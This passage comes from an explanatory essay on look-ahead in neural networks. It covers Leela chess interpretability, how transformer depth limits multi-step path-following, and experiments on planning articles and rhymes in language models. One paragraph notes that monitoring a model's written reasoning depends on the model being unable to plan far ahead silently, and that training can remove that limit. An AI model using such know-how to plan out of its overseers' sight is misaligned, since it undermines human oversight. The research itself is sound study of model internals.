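Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner's three tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers. Removing the single connection in L12H12 from the third move's square to the first's lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. These results show that look-ahead is common in the set, but not that it occurs in every puzzle.

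In a narrower group of puzzles, patching indicated look-ahead and the network still ranked the correct move first one layer before the end. Removing that connection displaced the move from first place in 29.9 per cent of this group. In those cases, the intermediate layer's correct choice depended on information from a future move's square.

In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still ranked first after the final attention step, and only the last MLP displaces it. The correct moves are mostly checks and captures, and 87 per cent of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, but Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68 per cent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which suits ordinary positions but fails when the winning line begins by giving up a piece.

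To test this explanation, they used scores from the chess program Stockfish for properties such as king safety and the opponent's threats. They found that shifting Leela's activations in certain directions made its final choices favour these properties more or less. Shifting the activations at layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. They had calculated the direction from ordinary positions and chosen the strength of the shift on a different set of puzzles.

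On that other set, the intervention raised the solve rate from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, but it also made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved, so it does not simply reverse one fault. With the intervention, Leela solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the intervention does more than restore an answer that an earlier layer had found. Making Leela more aggressive will help with many puzzles because puzzles reward aggressive play. Still, randomly shifting the activations helped much less, which supports the view that caution is part of the cause.

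Leela's training objective would have favoured the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles if those positions had come up in training. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training procedure's search on the puzzles and found that it would have put 93.1 per cent of the target probability on the correct move. This counts against training on search results as an alternative explanation for the forgetting.

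BT4 shows a similar conflict. In one position examined by Lin and colleagues, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Suppressing a feature that registers White's own pawn on g2 raised the checkmate's probability to 90.6 per cent. The researchers traced its low initial probability to defensive considerations around that pawn. Miłosz and colleagues found that the correct move ranked second in 71 per cent of the puzzles BT4 failed. This fits the account of a late override, but it could also happen without one.

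The late layers also improve play. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, the policy one layer before the end reached a rating of 1,670, while the full network reached 2,268. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of BT4 on puzzles alone, the share it solved rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its playing strength fell by about 258 rating points. Better tactics therefore do not necessarily improve overall play, and a preference that overrides look-ahead in a puzzle may help in a game.

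For the choice criterion, this means that look-ahead can influence the choice of move without determining it. In a forgotten puzzle, Leela represents a line that begins with one move but plays another. Interventions show that the representation at the future move's square still pushes the output towards the first move of its line, so Leela uses the representation in choosing even when something else outweighs it. Simply comparing the line's first move with the move played would miss this influence. A better measure is whether representing the line makes its first move more likely than it would otherwise have been.

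This weakens negative results based only on what an animal or network does, including the finding that replay in Gillespie's rats did not predict the next arm, but it does not make them evidence for planning. If any mismatch could be attributed to an override, no behaviour would count against look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues could make their case because they removed a connection from the future move's square and saw support for the first move fall. Nobody has done the equivalent with the content of a rat's replay.

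## Why the number of layers does not fix the number of steps foreseen

A transformer's number of layers does not generally determine how many steps ahead it can look. Some networks look ahead more steps than they have layers, while others with 32 layers fail at four steps. Leela has 15 layers, and experimenters have traced its look-ahead to about the seventh move. Transformers do not generally work out one future step per layer, so the steps are not always readable in order, layer by layer.

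### Two ways to follow a chain

Suppose eight one-way links connect nine places, A to I, each leading from one place to the next. The network receives the links in scrambled order, and the token position for each place already holds the link that leaves it. The task is to find where a traveller who starts at A will end up.

One method follows the links one at a time. In the first round, the position for A reads its own link and gets B. In the second, it looks up the position for B and gets C, and so on until it gets I in the eighth. The other positions only supply their links when A looks them up.

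The other method updates every position in every round. Each position stores the furthest place known to be reachable from it, looks up the position for that place, and copies what that position stores.

| Position | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | E | I |
| B | C | D | F | I |
| C | D | E | G | I |
| D | E | F | H | I |
| E | F | G | I | I |
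| F | G | H | I | I |
| G | H | I | I | I |
| H | I | I | I | I |

A's reach grows from 1 step to 2, 4 and then 8 in three rounds, and a fourth round would extend it to 16. The first method counts reading A's own link as a round and the second does not, but even excluding that round, the first method needs seven rounds to reach 8 steps, while the second needs three.

Both methods need seven joins to make one path out of eight links. Following the links does them one at a time, while the second method does four of the joins A needs in the first round, two in the second and one in the third. A traveller starting at A doesn't need the rest of the work in the table. Attention suits the second method because every position can look up another and copy from it within the same layer.

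Position A holds B, C, E and I in turn, but never D, F, G or H, so an experimenter who probed A for each step in sequence would not find them all. If each position kept every step it had covered, the third and fourth steps would become readable in the same round, and the fifth to eighth would become readable together in the next. A's answer still depends on every link. If we remove the link from F to G, E gets no further than F, and A ends the third round with F instead of I.

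### A transformer that climbs one level per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer on a task of this kind and found something close to the first method. Each input listed the links of a tree with 16 nodes, then named a goal at the tip of one branch, followed by the root. The model had to output the path from root to goal, one node at a time. The model had six layers with one attention head each, and it got the whole path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 trees it had not seen.

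The first layer pairs the two ends of each link and copies the goal to the last token position. In each later layer, the attention head finds the link that leads to the node held at that position and copies in the node at the link's other end. The model works backward from the goal one level per layer, so its five remaining layers can climb five links.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head supplies only that node, the swap should not hurt performance. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five links.

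The model also solved trees with longer paths, so even here the number of layers does not cap the length of the path. At token positions whose original content it no longer needed, the model climbed from other nodes at the same time, and the last layers joined these pieces to the path from the goal. A probe could read the pieces after the fourth layer, scoring 92.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented links. Patching those positions with activations from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four links, little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that.

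When the goal is out of range, the model also uses a cruder heuristic, favouring next nodes that have further branches, since a dead end can't lead to a distant goal. This often gives the right answer without any information about the path, so the 99.7 per cent may overstate how often the model traced a path to the goal. The analysis also covers only trees whose links came in order from the tips towards the root.

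### Transformers that join segments

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of the second method. Its networks received a set of one-way links, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path to the goal. The paper measures the look-ahead a problem requires as the length of the path to the goal, or of the longest competing path if that is shorter. A six-layer network was trained on 883 million graphs with up to 41 nodes and look-ahead spread evenly up to 20 steps. It solved new graphs almost perfectly, although following one link per layer would have taken it only six steps.

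In this network, the position for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets, which can double the number of steps they cover. Six rounds of doubling could in principle reach 64 steps. To identify this algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time to find which mattered, then altered parts of the input to find what information each of these used. They counted a graph as explained only if, for every node on the path, an unbroken chain of merges carried information from that node's position in the first layer to the output. They report that the algorithm explained almost all the examples in the trained networks, and that the method did not find it in an untrained one.

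The merges often combined smaller sets than they could have. A network trained on problems of up to 12 steps solved problems of 13 and 14 steps but none longer, although full doubling in six layers would have reached much further. So the number of layers and the method together are not enough to predict how far a network looks ahead.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) reports a more regular pattern on a simpler task. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop goes from the final "a" back to the previous "a", then on to the "b" after it. The second hop goes from that "b" back to the previous "b", then on to "c". Trained transformers with four, five and six layers handled up to 4, 8 and 16 hops, respectively. The paper proves that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, and the trained networks matched this formula. For example,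 eight hops take five layers, two more than the three rounds in the table.

The transformer can use fewer layers because it processes all the positions at once. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network that reads the letters one at a time needs at least k layers for the same task, unless its internal state is very large.

### What fixed depth rules out

The mathematical limits on what a transformer can do in one pass hold only under certain conditions, though people sometimes cite them as if they ruled out look-ahead.

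*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) reviews two limits on transformers with a fixed number of layers. Such transformers cannot decide, for graphs of every size, whether a path connects two nodes, and they cannot recognise every *regular language*, a class of patterns that includes tracking which cup hides a ball through any number of swaps. Both results assume that activations have limited precision. Under that assumption, fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve when their gates can take majority votes. Both results also depend on the conjecture, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, that TC⁰ leaves out some problems that ordinary circuits of logarithmic depth can solve.

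Merrill and Sabharwal prove that both obstacles disappear when depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Their transformer repeats one block of layers about log₂ n times on an input of size n. A transformer with fixed depth would need either a width that grows faster than any power of n or more than a logarithmic number of written reasoning steps. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) shows that logarithmic depth is also enough for finding shortest paths, a task closer to planning, if the network is wide enough.

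Sanford and colleagues argue that the depth must grow at least in proportion to log k, whatever method the network uses. Their proof requires the network's width times its number of heads to grow more slowly than k, because otherwise a single position might gather so much of the input that extra layers become unnecessary. It also requires k to grow with the length of the input. Finally, it relies on the conjecture that a large group of computers, each holding a small part of a graph, needs a number of communication rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes.

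All of these limits describe what happens as problems grow without end. For any fixed size of graph, some number of layers is enough, and that number is often modest. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs of 128 nodes and 80 layers for graphs of 2.1 billion, which is two more layers each time the number of nodes doubles. Their construction assumes an idealised form of attention, and it shows that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

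Sanford's formula implies that 15 layers could follow 16,383 hops. This number doesn't measure how far Leela looks ahead, because a chess network has to work out the legal moves for itself and choose among many branches. But it does mean that limited depth is no reason to doubt that a 15-layer network could represent its third or fifth move.

### Whether training finds the method

What a network learns depends heavily on its training examples, and harder examples can leave it with less look-ahead. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer whose reach can triple with each layer, so that L layers can handle graphs where connected nodes are up to 3^L links apart. They prove that graphs within this range push training towards an exact, general method, while graphs beyond it push training towards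 a shortcut based on how many links each node has. When they left out the graphs beyond this range, both the simplified network and a standard transformer learned the exact method.

Saparov and colleagues found that a network trained on ordinary random graphs, where long paths are rare, did poorly even on problems that needed five steps. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded. Making the network larger did not make the task easier to learn, and letting it write out its search did not solve the problem either.

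Accuracy alone does not show that a network has learned to trace paths. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers learned almost perfectly which nodes of a grid were connected, but failed to generalise on graphs made of separate chains. The paper's explanation is that a grid's nodes fit into a space of few dimensions, where their positions show whether a path exists. A network that uses such coordinates can give the right answer without representing any intermediate node.

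### How many steps language models manage without writing them down

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis measured this in *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026) using star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length run out from a central node. The model sees the links in random order, along with the name of a target node at the end of one branch, and must immediately name the first node on that branch. Every branch looks the same from the centre, so the model has to connect the branch's two ends. Xu et al. trained each model on one branch length at a time and gave it no credit for partial progress. They started at three links because with two the model can name the node next to the target.

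| Model | Preparation | Longest branch handled better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 links |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o, version of August 2024 | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, version of March 2026 | None | 5 |
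| GPT-5.4, version of March 2026 | Worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer still failed at four links when it had 16 or 32 layers instead of 8. If each layer added a step, it would have had more layers than it needed.

A model can do better than chance and still be wrong most of the time. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect up to four links, but at six links and ten branches it was right about 42 per cent of the time, when guessing among the branches would give 10 per cent. The researchers tested each OpenAI model on only 100 graphs of each kind and could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so seven links may not be its limit.

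The networks could also compute more than these figures suggest. Models fine-tuned on five links could then solve branches of up to eight, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight did no better than guessing. The small transformer reached six links, with two branches, after Xu and colleagues taught it to write out the steps and then gradually removed them. Saparov's six-layer network managed 20 steps after training on a mix of easy and hard problems. The ceiling that Xu and colleagues found is mainly a limit on what a model *discovers* when only a complete solution is rewarded. Models allowed to write out the path learned to solve 20 links within 20 training updates.

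Xu and colleagues see their result as support for monitoring what language models write while they reason, since a model that can't plan far ahead silently has to write out longer plans. The result does support monitoring, but that support depends on how the model was trained, because training that moves from short problems to long ones can teach a model to make longer plans silently.

Performance also depends on where the links come from. In a star graph, they are all in the prompt. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts without written reasoning. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one came from ordinary training. A model that can trace five links through a prompt may therefore fail to connect two facts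 it learned in training. This may be because it finds the first answer in a layer too late for the second lookup, as could happen with the meaning of "bank" in the experiments by Lepori and colleagues.

### The order criterion restated

The joining method's answer depends on every step, but the method would fail the original order criterion because the steps do not appear one after another. The criterion should instead test whether the later parts of the path contribute to the choice *through* the parts in between.

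For a single forward pass, the criterion should therefore be that the choice depends on internal states that represent intermediate steps or stretches of the path. Those states must fit together according to the moves the environment allows. The network may compute them forward, backward, in pieces or all at once.

Testing this requires altering the network's intermediate states, not just its input. Any network that answers correctly will change its answer when we remove a link on the path, even if it has only memorised a list of graphs and their answers. In the chain from A to I, an experimenter could let the second round finish, then replace the content of position E with its content from a graph where E leads to Z. A network that joins segments should then answer Z. The same replacement at F should change nothing, because the result at A no longer depends on F's content by then.

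Brinkmann's network meets the restated criterion on paths of up to five links. Its heads supply particular nodes on the way to the goal, and the swaps between trees show that the choice depends on those nodes. On longer paths, patching the stored pieces changed the output, but nobody has shown that it changed to the answer the new pieces implied. Saparov's requirement of an unbroken chain of merges is close to the criterion itself. Xu and colleagues offer weaker evidence, based on the small transformer's attention and the larger models' mistakes. When the larger models failed on long branches, they often named a node further along the correct branch, as they would if they had traced the path back from the target and stopped too soon.

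For Leela to meet the criterion, information about the fifth move would have to reach the first by way of the third, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

The restated criterion excludes a network that judges a path from coordinates on a grid or from the number of links at each node. It also helps avoid rejecting a network too quickly. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) examines language models that reason through a few extra activations instead of written words. On four-step questions, a model that wrote out its reasoning favoured the correct next item at each step. A model trained to use the extra activations favoured the final answer from the first activation onward, which the paper takes as a sign that it never tracked the steps in between. The extra activations corrected only 17 of 500 answers, so they contributed little. But models with two or four layers did move through the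 steps in turn, while those with eight or twelve did not. A deeper network might have combined the steps inside its first pass. Distinguishing this from a shortcut would require altering an intermediate step within that pass and checking whether the answer changed to match.

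## Testing for look-ahead in language models

A chess network chooses its move in one forward pass, but a language model runs a new pass for every token, so a claim that it "plans" can mean two things. Within one pass, the model might represent a word it has not yet reached and use it to choose the next word, for example by writing "an" because "accountant" is coming. Or it might follow a plan across many passes, for example by choosing a rhyme and then writing a whole line that leads to it. A model could do either without the other, and the evidence for planning within a single pass is much stronger than the evidence for planning across a whole line.

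### What counts as planning a word

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for an internal representation of a later word. The representation must cause the model to produce that word at some point after the next token, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to produce a context in which the word fits, which they call backward planning.

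The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would meet the forward condition. But the model can predict the next word, "is", without knowing the capital, so the representation would fail the backward condition. Look-ahead requires both conditions, because the future word has to help choose the present one.

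Reading a future word from a model's activations establishes neither condition, as Hanna and Ameisen confirmed by repeating an earlier probing experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. From the last token of the prompt, a probe predicted which of four common animals would appear, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and the original animal usually still appeared. Preparing for a particular animal would also have helped the models little, since the words before it, such as "a small, curious", would suit many animals.

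### How "accountant" leads to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's main test gives the model a completed example that shows the expected form of answer, followed by a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun.

Hanna and Ameisen traced the computation using *transcoders*, auxiliary networks trained to imitate each MLP using features like those Lin and colleagues found in the chess network BT4. They then calculated how much each feature directly raises the activity of later ones. The calculation treats attention weights as fixed, so it misses any influence a feature has on where the model attends.

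In Qwen-3 14B, the description activates features for accounting at the final word, "is". These activate features that promote "accountant", which in turn activate features that raise the probability of "an". All of this happens within the forward pass that produces the article.

The accounting features also respond to text that merely mentions accountants, so they do not seem to be specific to planning. Here they represent a *future* word because the noun has not appeared yet and because of what they cause the model to write.

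### Results by model size

The test set has 353 descriptions that call for "a" and 105 that call for "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen therefore scored the two articles separately. All five models whose features they traced, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were right on more than 80 per cent of the "a" descriptions, but their accuracy differed on the "an" descriptions.

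| Qwen-3 model | Chooses "an" when it should | Features for the coming noun on those examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | Never | Very few |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, more often in the larger model | Many when it is right, far fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | More than 80 per cent of the time | Many in both cases |

Ignorance of the noun does not fully explain the smaller models' failures. In a parallel task, they could work out the number that came after the verb but mostly did not use it to choose the verb. The task was to complete problems such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models below 8 billion parameters mostly failed to choose "is" when the answer was one, and some wrote "there are 1 dog", although every model gave the right number once it had the right verb.

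A model that succeeds at one kind of agreement may fail at another. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, even the best model chose the feminine "la" correctly no more than about 60 per cent of the time. Its activations contained few features for the upcoming noun, and altering those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn these abilities piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in training, instead of learning one general method of planning.

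### Removing and boosting the planned word

To test whether the models use the noun features, Hanna and Ameisen intervened on them. When a model had chosen the right article, they set the features for the coming noun to zero. When it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied those features by five.

Removing the features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely. Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models seem to have the connection from noun to article but often fail to activate the noun strongly enough. Multiplying randomly chosen features instead did not improve performance.

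Neither intervention had much effect where the correct article was "a". A model can write "a" by default and needs information about the noun mainly when the default is wrong. Jenner and colleagues applied the same idea when they selected chess puzzles, keeping positions that a weaker network got wrong.

### Does the noun favour its article directly?

The results so far may have a simpler explanation. Each feature adds a list of numbers to the running activation, and the model scores possible next tokens by comparing that activation with a stored list for each token. The numbers the "accountant" feature adds might happen to resemble the list stored for "an". Boosting the feature would then raise the score for "an" even if nothing in the network used the noun to select an article.

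Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting or removing the noun features while holding all other features at their original values, so that only the direct effect on the output could remain. Removal did less damage than before, and boosting hurt performance as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through later features, including those that make one article more likely than the other. In a separate test, they boosted the noun features while models continued ordinary stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which would be surprising if the noun features directly made their articles more likely.

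One could also argue that a model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so writing "an" only starts that word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also match the verb to the number in "there is 1 dog left", where a single stored phrase is less plausible. Even if "an accountant" were a stored unit, the tracing and the interventions suggest that the model represents the noun before writing the article and uses that representation to choose the article. The model would not need to represent the noun if it had instead stored a link from the description directly to the article.

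Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found similar effects in a wider range of models, covering 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". For each noun, they averaged a model's activations over questions that called for it. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activation at one token near the end of a new question. This method, called steering, shifted both the noun and the article in the expected direction in all 23 models.

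This is weaker evidence that the noun determines the article. Questions about eyes and hearts call for different articles as well as different nouns, so the average difference could carry separate information about each. Maar and colleagues addressed a related problem in a small test of Gemma 3 27B, using questions such as how many keys remain if there were seven and four were lost. For that question, steering towards "one" made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of cases and "1" in 58 per cent. When they supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so steering must have changed more than the verb. But across all the test questions whose answer was three, steering changed the number to one only 9 per cent of the time.

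### How information reaches later passes

A model that chooses "an" because it plans to say "accountant" needs that plan only until the next word, but a planned rhyme has to influence a word that may be eight or ten tokens away, and the model runs another forward pass for each one.

When a model generates text, the software usually keeps the keys and values that each layer computed at earlier positions. The next pass then processes only the newest token, and attention reads the stored keys and values for the earlier ones. New tokens never change them, so information stored at the end of a poem's first line remains available, unaltered, to every pass that writes the second, without the sustained activity a brain would need to hold it.

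An experimenter can test for a plan by altering the activation at one early position. This changes what every later pass reads there, so a single intervention can affect a word many tokens later.

But storage also makes it possible to rhyme without planning, because the last word of the first line stays available too. A model could generate most of the second line before selecting a rhyme, then use that earlier word to choose one as the line is about to end. Evidence for a plan has to show that the rhyme influenced the words leading up to it.

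### Preparation and by-products

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a model would store information that later passes use, even though each pass has only its own next token to predict. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it doesn't help with the current prediction. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and the same information happens to be useful in later passes.

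They separate the two by changing how the model learns. Training minimises the sum of the prediction errors ℓⱼ at all positions. If θᵢ stands for the model's weights as used at position i, the direction in which training adjusts the weights depends on

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The gradient terms with j = i improve position i's own prediction. The terms with j greater than i change what position i computes in order to improve later predictions, and only these train the model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues removed them, a method they call myopic training. If a model trained this way does as well as an ordinary one, the information each position computes for its own prediction is enough to support the later ones.

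They first built a task in which preparation helps. At each position, the network receives a random number x and the result of a weighted coin toss. On tails, it has to output x. On heads, it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can calculate one sine at each position in its first layer and add up ten stored results in its second. Without that preparation, it would have to calculate ten sines at once.

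When heads came up 30 per cent of the time, the ordinary network had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one an error of 1.03. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. When heads came up only 1 per cent of the time, any given sine had a 90 per cent chance of never being needed, but the ordinary network's error was still far lower, at 0.096 against 1.10.

Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 on ordinary text. By-products of predicting the next token mostly explained how well those models performed. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B. Look-ahead also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before an output can carry information mainly about the next few tokens in one setting, but about more distant tokens when a model is trained on a task that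 requires it.

Look-ahead differs from both pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In the sine task, the network pre-caches a result computed from a number it has already received, but it doesn't represent any future output. A model could learn to represent "accountant" even under myopic training, because the noun helps it choose the next word, "an". That representation would be both a breadcrumb in Wu's terms and an example of look-ahead. Pre-caching matters more for a plan that spans a line. A rhyme stored before the line begins probably helps little with the line's first word, so training would reinforce storing it mainly because it helps with later words.

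### Rhyming couplets in Claude

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues looked for such a plan in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar and colleagues describe this as the first study of implicit planning in poetry generation. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before it wrote the second line, features for the candidate endings "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

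When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" much more often. It also changed the earlier words, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit" and dropping the comparison introduced by "like". The researchers could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a feature for that word. In a random sample of 25 other poems, inserting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

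These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, and the planned word affected the structure of a whole line. However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model, and that outsiders cannot reproduce them.

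Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar finding in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a method that converts activations into written descriptions. For one couplet, the descriptions show the model planning to end its rhyme with "rabbit". Like a successful probe, such a description does not show that the words of the line depend on the plan.

### Rhyming couplets in open models

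Results from openly available models are more mixed. Maar and colleagues steered their 23 models between ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight". After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines diverge after "above", five words before the end.

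To test whether the second line prepares for its rhyme, researchers removed the first line and the last word of each generated second line, then had the model supply a new last word. If the rhyme had shaped the wording, the new word should belong to the right rhyme family more often than chance. It did in every model, and lines steered toward a new rhyme led to it almost as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

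Subject matter may account for some of this. First lines ending in "-ight" are often about light or night, and a second line on the same subject makes "bright" easy to guess. Steering reduces the problem because the first line then doesn't have the target rhyme. But the steering signal is an average over lines with the target rhyme, so it may also carry some of their subject matter.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less preparation in Qwen-3. They collected 985 first lines and identified features for the sound at the end of each. When they weakened these and strengthened the features for a different sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters also changed the wording in the middle of the line more than expected by chance. But when the researchers removed the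 last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme, it succeeded equally often with the original and the altered wording.

The features Hanna and Ameisen traced suggest why. Qwen-3 usually starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that detect the approaching ending cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and carry its sound forward. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features early in the line, the larger models rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

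Differences between the two tests may explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of information about the rhyme, so even a slight hint in the wording could show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could hide a slight hint. A small amount of preparation in Qwen-3 would be consistent with both results.

Some larger Qwen-3 models seem to plan short phrases. Hanna and Ameisen found features for a particular word, such as "night", that became active before the model wrote "in the night". They then used such features to steer models through ordinary stories. Even for the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the results contained the word, were coherent, and had adapted their wording to suit it.

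### What the line break holds

How to interpret these experiments depends on which position the researchers alter. The last word of the first line has a sound whether or not the model is planning, so steering there may do little more than make the model treat "wing" as a word ending in "-ight" and then find a rhyme in the usual way. Since a line break has no sound of its own, if altering it changes the rhyme, the model has stored something there that it will use in the next line.

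Steering at the last word worked in all the models Maar et al. tested, typically in the lower layers, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This weakens the support for their description of implicit planning as a universal mechanism, because the evidence for most of the models comes from the last word, where a plan is hardest to distinguish from the sound of a word already written.

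In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the two positions in 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could often predict the final rhyme word from the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But in general text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

They then used activation patching between lines with different endings. When they replaced the activation at "fright" with the one for "fear", for example, a model completed the next line with "someone would appear". Patching the last word worked well in most models. Patching the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where doing so at layer 33 of 62 produced the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time. No other model exceeded 7 per cent, even when the researchers patched the line break in every layer at once. They did not test any Gemma 2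 models, so their result does not conflict with Maar's.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui traced the change to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads carried produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the line break varied between pairs from 40 to 90 per cent.

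Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not at the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. This counts against the possibility that the line break holds only a record of the old sound and nothing about the coming line. The five heads do copy information from a word already written, but a simple record of the last sound should appear at both line breaks.

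In most cases, these models seem to store a sound rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the ending between "light" and "night", which rhyme, they changed the probabilities by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The models may also keep more than one copy of it. Gemma 3 27B could still plan well when the researchers blocked attention to either the last word or the line break alone, but not when they blocked both.

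The stored rhyme seems to matter mostly towards the end of the line. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but they influence the next token only at certain points, usually late in the line. In four couplets that Maar and colleagues analysed, replacing the output of these two heads reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering.

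### Which criteria language models meet

The table shows how the criteria apply to both kinds of planning. Where "before" or "in order" would be unclear for a forward pass, it uses the restated criteria.

| Criterion | "An" before "accountant" in Qwen-3 14B | A rhyme before its line |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Met | Met for particular words in Claude 3.5 Haiku, mostly for sounds in Gemma |
| Precedence | Met: features for the noun feed into the choice of article | Met in Claude and two Gemma models, where the line break affects the words after it |
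| Order | Not tested: the noun follows the article directly | Not shown |
| Choice | Met where the article is "an" | Met in Claude's examples, partly in open models |
| Flexibility | Partly: the noun changes with the description, but its article never does | Met for a new ending, which changed the line without retraining |
| Cause | Met: altering the noun features changes the article as predicted | Met in Claude's examples, disputed for the wording of lines in open models |
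| Thinking time | Cannot apply within one pass | Not tested |

Before the rats in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment set off, their place cells represented both the home well and a path to it. A rhyme word represented at the line break resembles the well, but none of these studies of language models shows a model also representing, in order, the words that will lead to the rhyme.

Claude's "rabbit" features come closest to showing sequential look-ahead. In the forward pass that wrote "like", they activated features for making a comparison, which helped produce the word. This links the planned ending to one step, but only as the model takes that step. The model could write the whole line this way, choosing each word to suit the ending without representing the words in between in advance.

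## Recurrent networks given extra thinking steps

A transformer runs the same layers for every input, so it can't take longer over a difficult choice, as a rat can by pausing at a fork. To test the thinking-time criterion on an artificial network, researchers need one that can process the same observation more than once before acting. The network they have studied most closely plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target.

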